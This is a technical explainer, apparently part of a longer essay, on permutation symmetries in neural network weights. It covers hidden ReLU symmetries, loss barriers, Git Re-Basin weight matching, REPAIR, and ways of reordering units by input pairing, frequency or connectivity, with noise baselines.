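Fefferman (1994) extended the result to tanh networks with any number of layers. He assumed that all weights and biases are non-zero, that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and that the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit is never a simple fraction. Almost every choice of weights meets these conditions. If two such networks compute the same function, they must have the same depth and layer sizes, and their weights can differ only by reordering and sign flips. According to *Neural network identifiability for a family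 of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019), Fefferman chose these conditions because his proof needed them, so they are probably stricter than necessary. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) later resolved the question for tanh networks in general.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

Two ReLU networks that compute the same function sometimes, but not always, have the same weights up to reordering of neurons and positive rescaling. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) proves that they do under certain conditions, even when the two networks agree only on a limited domain of inputs. In many ReLU networks, however, the weights can change in other ways without changing the function. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call these changes hidden symmetries in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*.

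In a small example, a network has one input x and two first-layer units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). A unit in the next layer computes ReLU(h₂ + w·h₁) with a negative weight w. For x = 3, the sum is 3w, which is negative, so the unit outputs 0. For x = −3, h₁ is 0 and the unit outputs 3. Changing w from −1 to −5 doesn't change any output, because h₁ and the later unit are never active together.

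Grigsby and colleagues list three other causes. A unit may be off for every input. A later layer may erase distinctions that earlier layers made. Or the values reaching a layer may use only some of the available dimensions, so weights in the unused directions have no effect.

Whether a network's function determines its weights depends on the boundaries in input space where its units switch on or off. A first-layer unit's boundary is flat, and its position determines the unit's incoming weights up to scale. A second-layer unit's boundary bends where it crosses a first-layer boundary, and the size of the bend depends on the weight between the two units. If the two boundaries never cross, the network's function may not determine that weight.

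Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved that if no layer in a ReLU architecture is wider than the one before it, some networks with that architecture have no hidden symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues proved the same for architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. In both cases, the networks without hidden symmetries fill a positive volume of weight space, though not necessarily most of it.

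The second proof requires that all boundaries in neighbouring layers cross and that each region where the function is linear corresponds to a single pattern of active units. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) credits Ramakrishnan with an example showing that these conditions are not sufficient. The published proof therefore seems to need some repair, although the 2026 paper's title suggests a conclusion similar to the proof's.

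Grigsby and colleagues also drew 5,000 random networks for each design, with the input as wide as the hidden layers, to estimate how common hidden symmetries are. For each network, they counted the independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function. This count can't exceed the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function. A network that reaches this maximum probably has no hidden symmetries.

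| Width | Share at the maximum, 4 weight layers | Share at the maximum, 6 weight layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries were more common in deeper networks and rarer in wider ones. But when the input stayed at 5 dimensions, widening only the hidden layers made the symmetries slightly more common. All these networks were small and untrained, so the percentages don't apply to trained networks of ordinary size.

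The ReLU networks described earlier that copy signed inputs with a matrix M stacked above −M are also exceptions to the claim. They compute the same function for every invertible M, but most aren't reorderings of each other. Random weights would almost never form such opposite pairs, but using them is a natural way for a ReLU network to copy signed inputs.

### The loss barrier between two trained networks

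The theorems apply only to networks that give exactly the same outputs. Separately trained networks give slightly different outputs, so researchers test a pair of them by averaging their weights and checking whether the resulting network still works.

Write θ_A and θ_B for the weights of the two networks and L for the loss. The loss barrier between them is the maximum, over λ from 0 to 1, of

L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)].

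The first term is the loss at a point on the straight line between the networks. The bracketed term is what the loss would be at that point if it changed evenly along the line. Two networks are linearly mode connected if they have similar losses and the barrier between them is close to zero.

The order of the hidden units can create a barrier by itself. Suppose network A copies two non-negative inputs with W₁ = W₂ = I, and network B does the same with its two hidden units swapped:

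```
A:  W₁ = W₂ =  1  0      B:  W₁ = W₂ =  0  1      midpoint:  W₁ = W₂ =  0.5  0.5
               0  1                     1  0                            0.5  0.5
```

Both networks turn (1, 0) into (1, 0), but the midpoint turns it into (0.5, 0.5). With half the squared error as the loss, the barrier on this input is 0.25. Swapping B's hidden units back makes the two networks identical and removes the barrier.

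Entezari, Sedghi, Saukh and Neyshabur conjectured in 2021 that reordering would also work for networks trained from different starting weights. In the formal version given in *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022), a sufficiently wide network trained by stochastic gradient descent belongs, with high probability, to a set whose members can all be reordered so that the barrier between any two is close to zero.

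The original evidence was limited. Entezari and colleagues found that barriers between separately trained networks resembled barriers between random reorderings of a single network. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) point out in *Git Re-Basin* that this would also be true if no reordering could remove the barriers between separate networks. A direct search for reorderings that remove the barrier took days and succeeded only for networks with one hidden layer.

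### Matching units by their weights

Ainsworth and colleagues developed a much faster search called weight matching, which uses no data. It reorders network B to make its weights as similar as possible to network A's, measuring similarity by the sum of the products of corresponding weights. Reordering doesn't change the size of the weights, so the order that maximises this sum also minimises the distance between the networks.

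The procedure works on one hidden layer at a time:

1. Start with B in its original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and keep the order of all the others fixed.
3. Build a similarity matrix with a row for each of A's units in this layer and a column for each of B's. Each entry is the dot product of the two units' incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
4. Pair the rows with the columns one to one so that the sum of the chosen entries is as large as possible, and reorder B's units accordingly.
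5. Move to another hidden layer, and keep going through the layers until no order changes.

In symbols, the similarity matrix for layer ℓ is

S = W_ℓᴬ P_{ℓ−1} (W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}ᴬ)ᵀ P_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1}ᴮ,

where P_{ℓ−1} and P_{ℓ+1} are the current orders of B's neighbouring layers. These matrices are needed because a dot product makes sense only if both weight lists follow the same order.

Step 4 is a linear assignment problem. Take two networks with two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

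| Unit | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Similarity to B1 | Similarity to B2 | Similarity to B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| A2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| A3 | −1, 1 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 6 |

B1 has incoming weights (3, 2) and outgoing weight 1, B2 has (4, −1) and 1, and B3 has (−1, 1) and 2. For example, the similarity of A1 and B1 is 2·3 + 1·2 + 1·1 = 9.

Taking the largest available entry each time would pair A1 with B1, A3 with B3 and A2 with B2, for a total of 18. The best pairing instead matches A1 with B2, its second-largest entry, and leaves B1 for A2, for a total of 8 + 8 + 6 = 22.

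The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying all the orders. It first replaces each entry by its shortfall from the largest entry in its row, then subtracts the smallest shortfall in each column:

```
shortfall within rows         after subtracting column minima
      B1  B2  B3                    B1  B2  B3
A1     0   1   8              A1     0   0   8
A2     0   5   5              A2     0   4   5
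A3     5   9   0              A3     5   8   0
```

Both steps change the total of every complete pairing by the same amount, so they can't change which pairing is best. In the left-hand table, A1 and A2 both have their only zero under B1, so they can't both be paired at a zero. In the right-hand table, pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 uses only zeros. No shortfall is negative, so no other pairing can do better. In larger problems, the two steps often don't produce a complete pairing of zeros, and the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until there is one. The work grows roughly as n³ for n units, far more slowly than the number of possible orders, n!.

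For a network with one hidden layer, solving a single assignment problem gives the best order of the hidden units. With more hidden layers, the best order for each layer depends on the order of its neighbours, and finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Weight matching always stops eventually, because each change increases the total similarity and there are finitely many orders, but it may not find the best combination.

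When matching units between networks, it is important to compare their outgoing weights as well as their incoming ones. Ainsworth and colleagues show this with two tiny linear networks trained, in effect, to compute f(x) = x. Each has two hidden layers of two units. Network A carries the signal through the first unit of each layer and network B through the second, but their first-layer weights are almost the same. A single pass that compares only incoming weights leaves B's order unchanged, and the averaged network outputs about 0.5x. Weight matching swaps B's units in both layers, because the later weights differ depending on which units carry the signal. The averaged network then outputs almost exactly x.

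The effect is large in real networks too. After weight matching, the average of two ResNet50 networks (50-layer image classifiers) trained on ImageNet had 51% accuracy. Stopping the matching after one pass through the layers reduced this to about 7%.

### How far matching lowers the barrier

Ainsworth and colleagues completely removed the barrier between fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The networks had three hidden layers of 512 units, and matching them took about three seconds. They also removed the barrier between wide ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. A barrier remained at normal width but shrank as the networks grew wider. *BUMP* (2026) reports that Git Re-Basin needed widths 16 to 32 times the baseline. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67% compared with averaging the weights in their original order.

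The method also failed on narrow networks, networks early in training, the VGG design on MNIST, and ConvNeXts, which allow few reorderings. For MNIST networks, the outcome depended on the optimiser and learning rate too. A failure doesn't disprove the conjecture, because the search may have missed a better order. A ResNet50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ possible orders, which is too many to check.

Benzing and colleagues (2022) found that a reordering computed at the end of training could also connect the two networks at their random starting points. This fits the earlier argument that the starting weights determine each unit's role.

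Training matters to the conjecture, because Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two networks by hand that no reordering can connect. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the task is to recognise points with x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two units:

| Network | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | h₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁), h₂ = ReLU(−x₂) | ReLU(1 − h₁), ReLU(h₂) |
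| B | h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(1 + x₂) | ReLU(h₁), ReLU(1 − h₂) |

The output is minus the sum of the last two values, and a point counts as positive if the output is at least zero. Both networks output −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂) for every input in the square. But A tests x₂ in the first layer and x₁ in the second, while B does the reverse, so each has to carry the other input through the first layer. Reordering can only move units within a layer, so it can't put the matching tests in the same layer.

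There are four ways to reorder B, and for each one the midpoint between A and the reordered B misclassifies a quarter of the square, which is no better than calling every point negative.

So two networks can behave the same on all the relevant inputs without being reorderings of each other. The example doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only networks found by training. Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that low barriers come from a bias in the training procedure towards solutions that can be connected, but leave open how this bias works.

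### Why averaged units lose their signal

Matching did much worse on standard ResNets than on those in Ainsworth and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Jordan and colleagues traced much of the problem to a loss of variation inside the averaged network. They used activation matching, which pairs units to maximise the sum of the correlations between their values on training data. Even so, paired units typically had a correlation of only about 0.4.

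In the first layer, a unit of the midpoint network computes the average of its two parents' weighted sums. If both parents have variance V and correlation c, the average has variance

(0.5 + 0.5c)V,

which is 0.7V for c = 0.4. Later layers receive the weakened signals and average again. If each layer lost another 30%, less than 3% of the variance would remain after ten layers. The actual rate differs between networks, but Jordan and colleagues saw the variance in a 35-layer network fall almost to zero. The last layers then give nearly the same output for every input.

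REPAIR rescales and shifts each unit's weighted sum in the averaged network so that its mean and spread match the average of their values in the two original networks. About 5,000 training examples are enough to measure these quantities.

| Network | Data | Midpoint accuracy after matching | After matching and REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet20, 8 times normal width, batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
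| ResNet20, 8 times normal width, layer normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | Below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50, double width | ImageNet | Below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet18 networks had 95.5% accuracy, so their midpoint is almost as accurate after REPAIR. On ImageNet, the midpoint is still about 20 percentage points less accurate than the original networks for ordinary ResNet50s, and about 13 points less accurate for double-width ones.

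The two ResNet20 rows show why earlier results seemed to conflict. Layer normalisation rescales the signals for each input as the network runs, which partly makes up for the lost variance. Batch normalisation uses fixed statistics after training, so the loss of variance accumulates. Ainsworth and colleagues used layer normalisation in their CIFAR-10 networks, and for ImageNet they recalculated the batch statistics after averaging.

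REPAIR gives only qualified support to the conjecture. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the averaged network goes beyond reordering and straight-line interpolation. A correlation of 0.4 between matched units also means that one unit's signal accounts for only 16% of the variance in its partner's, so the units overlap in what they respond to but aren't the same units reordered.

### Matching aligns the strongest directions

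Averaging works even though matched units differ this much. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) found that matching reduced the distance between the two networks' weights by only 7% to 20%. This rules out the explanation that averaging works because reordering brings the weights so close together that the loss changes little between them.

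| Network | Data | Barrier at midpoint | Barrier predicted from local slope and curvature | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.96 | 6.6% |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.167 | 7.52 | 7.0% |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | −0.183 | 0.93 | 17.9% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | −0.033 | 0.036 | 20.3% |

A negative barrier means the midpoint's loss is lower than its parents' average loss. The predictions use the slope and curvature of the loss around each parent, which should make them accurate if the parents are close together. Most of the predictions are far too high, so the parents are too far apart for this approximation to work.

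We can convert these distances into a rough measure of similarity, the cosine between the two networks' weights, which is 1 for identical networks. If the weights start out perpendicular and equally long, a 7% reduction in distance gives a cosine of about 0.13 after matching, and a 20% reduction gives about 0.37.

Ito and colleagues use singular values to explain the low barriers. They trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed and found that the singular values in the hidden layers were almost the same in all ten. The networks therefore differ mainly in their singular vectors. Reordering can bring some of these vectors closer together across networks. According to Ito and colleagues, weight matching mostly aligns the directions with large singular values, which have the greatest effect on the output.

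An invented example shows how this can happen with little change in distance. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix consists of one learned direction with singular value 30, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per entry. The noise has a Frobenius norm of about 100, but it is spread over many directions, so it stretches no direction by more than a factor of about 6.3. Two such matrices with unrelated learned directions are about 148 apart. If reordering aligned the learned directions perfectly, the matrices would still be about 141 apart, only 4% less. But their average would keep the learned direction at its full strength of 30, whereas without alignment it would contain two directions at half strength.

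Ito and colleagues found the same kind of alignment with activation matching. They also tested Git Re-Basin's slowest method, the straight-through estimator, which searches for an order that minimises the loss of the midpoint, and found that its orders did not align the singular vectors. Alignment may well explain why weight matching works, but it can't be necessary for a low barrier.

### Transformers need rotations as well

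Reordering alone often leaves a barrier between transformers. One reason is the residual stream, where training can produce the same features along rotated axes. Pairing single coordinates can't undo a rotation. Theus and colleagues therefore match each part of a transformer with the changes that its symmetries allow:

- For the residual stream, they look for one rotation O shared by all blocks. If R_A and R_B hold the weights along the stream in the two models, they minimise ‖R_A − R_B O‖². This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution: if R_BᵀR_A has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then O = UVᵀ.
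- For the feed-forward layers, they use weight matching after applying the rotation.
- For attention heads, they compare the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, because any mixing of coordinates inside a head cancels in these products. A linear assignment then pairs the heads with the smallest total difference.

A further search, called learned matching, starts from these matches and adjusts all the transformations by gradient descent on the task's loss. Theus and colleagues report that these richer transformations give the first straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models. The method can also align models of different widths.

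Soft matching, which maps one unit to a weighted mixture of several, improved the results further. A softly matched model no longer computes exactly the same function, so the improvement suggests that the two models' units don't correspond one-to-one. Learned matching is also weaker evidence of shared structure than weight matching, because the search uses the loss directly and can find a low barrier without aligning the main directions, as the straight-through estimator did.

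### Why a flat path doesn't make the weights readable

There is good evidence that unit order is an obstacle to averaging networks. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarizes the field's findings: low-loss straight paths are typically absent between raw weights but often appear after accounting for symmetries. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) adds that networks built without permutation symmetry have shown low loss barriers without any matching of units.

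But the barrier measures only the loss of averaged networks, and several kinds of similarity could make it low. Wider networks have more possible orderings of their units, but width could also help averaging in some other way, a possibility that *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) raises in its title. If widening alone removed the barrier, a flat path would not be evidence that the units match after reordering.

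Most experiments also compare only two networks at a time. If all trained networks contained the same units in different orders, reordering networks B and C to match A would also match B with C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) calls this strong linear connectivity and argues that earlier experiments supported only a weak version, in which each pair may need its own reordering. However, the paper also found that a single reordering can align two networks throughout their training, and that barriers among three networks shrink as width increases. Ito and colleagues found that weight matching connects three or more networks better than the straight-through estimator does, as one would expect if weight matching finds structure that the networks share.

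Even a perfect match would not give the hidden units a meaningful order. In a handful of tests, Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network's units at random and then used weight matching to align the shuffled copy with the original. The algorithm recovered the exact order in three or four passes through the layers because it had the original as a reference, but that order was just the random one that training had produced. Matching B to A likewise puts B's units in A's order. Any weights the two networks share then appear in the same cells of their heat maps, but A's heat map is as hard to read as before.

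## How can a readable order be recovered within one network?

Without a second network to match against, one can order hidden units by the inputs they respond to, by a measured property such as frequency, or by their connections to one another. Each method can reveal a pattern that a random order hid. But each also makes noise look more orderly, so a pattern is evidence of structure only if it is clearer than what the same method finds in a random matrix.

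### Pairing each hidden unit with an input

The columns of the first weight matrix W₁ have a fixed order, which can serve as the reference in place of a second network. The Hungarian algorithm pairs hidden units with inputs, using the weights as similarity scores, and each unit moves to the position of its input. If the weights can be negative, their absolute values serve as the scores.

This recovers the order 2, 4, 1, 3 for the earlier 4 × 4 permuted identity. That order is easy to find without an algorithm because each row has only one non-zero weight, but in a trained matrix two units may both have their strongest weight on the same input.

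In ReLU networks that copy signed inputs, each input needs two partners, and no pairing helps with the dense solutions.

Statisticians call this task the planted matching problem, in which a solver must find a one-to-one pairing hidden in a table of random numbers. *The planted matching problem* (2021) traces it to tracking birds, cells or particles in a video. According to *The Planted Matching Problem* (2019), linear assignment is the obvious method, and the question is how much noise it can withstand.

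### How bright a diagonal can noise produce?

The algorithm returns a best order even for a matrix of pure noise. The following figures are calculated for independent Gaussian noise, not measured on trained networks.

Take an n × n matrix of standard normal noise. In any fixed order, the sum of the diagonal entries has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √n. The search chooses among n! such sums. The largest of N Gaussian variables with standard deviation s is on average at most s√(2 ln N), even if they are correlated. The best sum is therefore on average at most √(2n ln n!), and because ln n! is less than n ln n, the average chosen entry is at most

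√(2 ln n).

*Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field* (2020) uses the same bound. *Gaussian Assignment Process* (2021) proves that the best order comes close to this bound for large n. It does so by showing that even a greedy search, which goes row by row and takes the largest entry still available, comes close.

The whole matrix has a squared norm of about n², so the recovered diagonal accounts for at most a fraction of roughly 2 ln n / n of it.

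| Units | Ceiling on average diagonal entry | Ceiling on share of squared norm | Share without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 46% | 10% |
| 48 | 2.8 | 16% | 2% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 1.4% | 0.1% |

For 100 units, the true figure is somewhat lower. The average chosen entry is at least 2.1, which the greedy search reaches, and at most 2.5, the average largest entry in a row. The share is therefore between about 5% and 6.5%, or a little more if the search ignores signs. Such a diagonal would be easy to see in a heat map, even though the matrix has no structure.

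For residual blocks, Park's ratio divides the average diagonal entry by the typical size of an entry. His weakest true pair scored 1.76, but pure noise of the same size would have scored between about 1.8 and 2.2 if he had been free to reorder the rows. His result stands because he didn't search over row orders.

In a permuted identity matrix of 100 units with added noise of standard deviation 0.2 per entry, the 100 entries that were 1 before the noise contribute 104 to the squared norm, and the other 9,900 contribute 396. In the right order, the diagonal therefore holds 21% of the squared norm, well above the 9% ceiling for noise alone.

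Trained weights aren't Gaussian, and a few very large entries can raise the score that the search finds in noise. A safer baseline is to shuffle all the entries of the trained matrix and rerun the search, repeating this many times. One can also find the order from W₁ alone and then apply it to the columns of W₂. If the network copies through a permuted identity, W₂ should show a diagonal too. If both matrices are independent noise, the diagonal of W₂ should hold only about 1/n of its squared norm, because the search never used W₂.

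### How much noise hides the right order?

With more noise, the best-scoring order is no longer the true one. Suppose again that W₁ is a permuted identity with entries of 1, plus noise of standard deviation σ. One can estimate when recovery fails by counting the pairs of rows that the algorithm would rather swap:

1. In the right order, two rows contribute two entries close to 1. Swapping the rows replaces these with two entries of pure noise.
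2. The swap raises the total if the two new noise terms exceed the two old ones by more than 2. This difference has a standard deviation of 2σ.
3. The probability is therefore that of a standard normal variable exceeding 1/σ, which is roughly e^(−1/(2σ²)).
4. There are about n²/2 pairs of rows. The expected number of harmful swaps stays small only while 1/(2σ²) is larger than 2 ln n.

Exact recovery should therefore fail once σ exceeds about

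1/(2√(ln n)),

which is 0.23 for 100 units. The formula describes large n, and at 100 units the failure is gradual. The expected number of harmful swaps is about 0.04 at a noise level of 0.23, 1 at 0.28 and 11 at 0.35. (Exchanges among three or more rows can also go wrong, so errors begin somewhat earlier than these counts suggest.) In the example with noise of 0.2, the algorithm would nearly always find the exact order.

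*The broken sample problem revisited* (2025) gives a threshold for the related task of re-pairing two shuffled sets of correlated measurements. With many measurements per item, exact recovery needs a squared signal-to-noise ratio of 4 ln n, or σ = 1/(2√(ln n)) here. Getting almost all pairs right needs only 2 ln n, or σ below 0.33 for 100 units. *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* (2026) gives the same factor of 2 for independent Gaussian weights. With 100 units and σ = 0.33, a true entry of 1 is no larger than the noise ceiling σ√(2 ln n), and the true diagonal holds about 9% of the squared norm, which is also the most that noise alone can reach.

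A permuted identity can be detectable before it can be put in order. At σ = 0.33, the 10,000 entries sum to about 100 in any order, with a standard deviation of 33. This test works only if the gains have the same sign and the noise averages to zero.

### Sorting units by frequency in modular addition

Hidden units often do not copy a single input, so pairing them with inputs reveals little. One can instead measure a property of each unit and sort the units by it. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 3 + 4 = 2 with modulus 5.

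Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives a formula for weights that solve this task for any modulus p. His network has one input for each possible value of the first number a, one for each value of the second number b, and one output for each possible answer q. It has no biases, and its activation function squares each sum. Every hidden unit has a frequency k and two phases φ and ψ:

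- The weight from the first number is cos(2πka/p + φ).
- The weight from the second number is cos(2πkb/p + ψ).
- The weight to the answer is cos(2πkq/p + φ + ψ).

Squaring the sum of the two incoming waves produces, among other terms, a wave that depends on a + b. Multiplying this wave by the outgoing weight contributes the term ½ cos(2πk(a + b − q)/p), in which the phases have cancelled. The other terms keep phases that differ randomly between units, so they largely cancel across a wide layer. The remaining waves all peak at the correct answer. For example, with p = 5 and frequencies 1 and 2, the two cosines sum to 2 for the correct answer and −0.5 for each of the others.

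Gromov's formula uses k both as a unit's frequency and as its position, so it lists the units in order of frequency. Training doesn't put them in that order, so Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, write the same formula with a random permutation σ(k) in place of k to account for the permutation symmetry of the hidden units. A plot of the trained W₁ has a wave in every row, because its columns are in numerical order, but neighbouring rows have unrelated frequencies and phases.

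To sort the units, one applies a Fourier transform to each row, which measures how strongly each frequency contributes to it. The rows are then ordered by their strongest frequency and, within each frequency, by phase. In a plot of the transformed weights, the bright cells form a staircase with one step per frequency. In a plot of the sorted rows before the transform, the rows that share a frequency form slanted stripes, because each is a slightly shifted copy of the one above.

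Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden ReLU units, trained on 30% of all sums modulo 113. It fitted the training examples quickly but solved new ones only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. Only five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered much in the trained network. Most hidden units responded to a single frequency, and their output weights contained only that frequency. Sorting the output matrix's 512 columns, one per hidden unit, by frequency would therefore divide most of them into five groups. Ten waves, two per frequency, reproduced the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its norm.

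Even a row of random weights has a strongest frequency, so sorting random rows by that frequency would also produce a faint staircase. In a row of 113 random weights, the strongest of the 56 possible frequencies accounts for about 8% of the variation on average, compared with 1.8% for a typical frequency. To distinguish learned rows from random ones, Gromov measured how concentrated each row's frequencies are. He scaled the row's Fourier coefficients so that their squares added up to 1, then summed their fourth powers. The result is near 1/p for a flat mixture of frequencies and much higher for a regular wave. In his trained networks, the average rose as the networks learned to generalise, but remaining noise kept it below the value for the exact formula.

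There is also evidence that was not used in the sorting. Gromov found that the phases of the outgoing weights were usually close to φ + ψ, as expected from his formula. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

Doshi and colleagues tested what the units do by training networks on sums, 35% of which had wrong answers. Without regularisation, the networks memorised the wrong answers and still solved new sums correctly. Their units fell into two groups, one with regular waves and one without. Removing units in order from least to most regular lowered accuracy on the memorised wrong answers, while accuracy on new sums stayed high. Removing them in the reverse order had the opposite effect. A unit's regularity is therefore some evidence of its role, whatever its position in the matrix.

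The staircase is cleaner in some networks than in others. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines ReLU networks in which some hidden units have no periodic weights, and it compares the periodic weights with square waves as well as cosines. The number of steps can also depend on the training method. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), recovering 95% of the full test accuracy took 6.7 input frequencies on average after ordinary training with Adam, but 9.3 after training with another learning rule.

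### Ordering units by their connections

A matrix between two hidden layers has no labelled axis to pair units with or measure frequencies along, but we can still place units near the ones they connect to strongly.

Treat the network as a graph in which A_ij, the strength of the connection between units i and j, is the absolute value of the weight between them. Let D be the diagonal matrix of each unit's total connection strength. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A. If v lists a position for every unit, then

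vᵀLv = sum over connected pairs of A_ij(v_i − v_j)²,

which is small when strongly connected units have similar positions. Giving every unit the same position makes it zero, and that is the first eigenvector of L. The second eigenvector is the best list of a given length whose positions add up to zero. Spectral ordering sorts the units by its entries.

For example, take four units connected in a chain A–B–C–D, which the computer happens to store in the order C, A, D, B:

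```
        C    A    D    B        second eigenvector
C       2    0   -1   -1             -0.27
A       0    1    0   -1              0.65
D      -1    0    1    0             -0.65
B      -1   -1    0    2              0.27
```

Sorting the entries from largest to smallest gives the order A, B, C, D. The reverse order is equally good because flipping all the signs of an eigenvector gives another eigenvector.

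The graph of a permuted identity consists of separate pairs, each made up of one row and one column. Any list v that gives both members of each pair the same position makes vᵀLv zero, so no single order is best. If each pair has a different position, sorting the rows and columns by v reveals a diagonal, but the order of the pairs along it is arbitrary.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used a scaled version of the Laplacian to divide units into clusters. They usually took its first 12 eigenvectors, which give every unit 12 coordinates, and grouped nearby units into 12 clusters. They scored the result by its normalised cut. This is the share of each cluster's total connection strength that goes to units in other clusters, added up over all clusters.

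Reordering units can't change this score, because the nodes of a graph have no order. Filan and colleagues therefore made their baseline by shuffling the individual weights within each layer, which keeps the same values but destroys their arrangement. In one test, they trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and removed 90% of the weights. They then compared each network with 320 shuffled versions of itself, dividing every network into 10 clusters.

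| Data | Dropout | Crossing probability, trained | Crossing probability, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 71% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 67% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 70% | 73% | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 65% | 73% | 10 of 10 |

The trained networks clearly differ from the shuffled ones, but the difference is small. Around two thirds of the connection strength crosses between clusters, so a heat map sorted by cluster would show only faint blocks. With two clusters instead of 10, no network was significantly more clusterable than its shuffles. Spectral ordering uses the second eigenvector, which is closely related to the best division into two, so it may find little in these networks.

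All the ImageNet convolutional networks that Filan and colleagues tested were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles. Convolutional VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 typically weren't, unless training combined dropout with removing weights.

The clusters may partly reflect separate processing of different parts of the input. Filan and colleagues trained networks on two small images side by side. The networks were more clusterable, relative to shuffled copies, when the task was to add the two images' class numbers modulo 10 than when both images showed the same class. Processing the two images separately is useful for adding their class numbers.

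### Identity layers in parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits the weights into pieces that the network uses on different inputs, rather than sorting the units. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write each matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each one column multiplied by one row. They train these so that as few as possible matter for any one input. They use small helper networks to predict how important each subcomponent is, and check the predictions during training by shrinking the supposedly unimportant subcomponents by random amounts.

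One test network deliberately includes an identity matrix. It squeezes five features into two dimensions, multiplies by a 2 × 2 identity, and expands the result again. The method found five subcomponents for the first matrix, one per feature, and two for the identity. In a larger version with 40 features and 10 dimensions, it found 40 and 10.

The subcomponents of an identity needn't look like one. For example:

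```
 0.64  -0.48       0.36  0.48       1  0
-0.48   0.36   +   0.48  0.64   =   0  1
```

The diagonal appears only in the sum of the two subcomponents. Any other invertible 2 × 2 matrix, such as a rotation or a permuted identity, also needs two subcomponents, so finding two that are always active together shows that the layer is a single linear map, but not which one. Bushnaq and colleagues could recognise the identity because they had inserted it themselves, in coordinates whose order they knew.

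Some of their plots reorder the subcomponents. These plots show how important each subcomponent is for each input feature, in a network that computes 100 functions with 50 hidden units. For each feature in turn, the plotting procedure picks the unused subcomponent with the highest importance and places it next. This greedy sort pushes large values onto the diagonal whatever the data, so the off-diagonal values are better evidence. In the first matrix, each subcomponent matters for only one feature, which sorting alone couldn't achieve. Their plots of how much each hidden unit contributes keep the units in their stored positions.

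In the second matrix, the choice of setting can create a pattern. At a suitable setting, the matrix splits into 50 subcomponents that are active together for every feature, so the importance plot has no meaningful diagonal. With too much pressure to use few subcomponents, the matrix splits into roughly one per feature. An older method also split it by feature, which Bushnaq and colleagues now consider a mistake caused by a poorly chosen setting. In their own method, too much pressure also made the decomposed network reproduce the original's outputs less accurately.

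One suggested test for language models is to insert an identity matrix into some layer and check that the method recovers it as one component. The importance values cannot yet be trusted without further checks. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports on a successor that searches for damaging combinations of removals. After 320 search steps, removing subcomponents that the method had marked unimportant could still change a model's output drastically.

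### One matrix can have several readable orders

Sorting by a property assumes that the property matters to the network, and a tidy picture doesn't prove that it does. Even the frequency order in modular addition is partly a convention. Suppose we list the inputs of Nanda and colleagues' network as 0, 105, 97, 89, adding 105 modulo 113 each time. Addition works the same way on the new positions, but the wave frequencies change from 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 to 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36. Sorting by frequency then puts the five groups in a different order, and the new picture is as regular as the old one.

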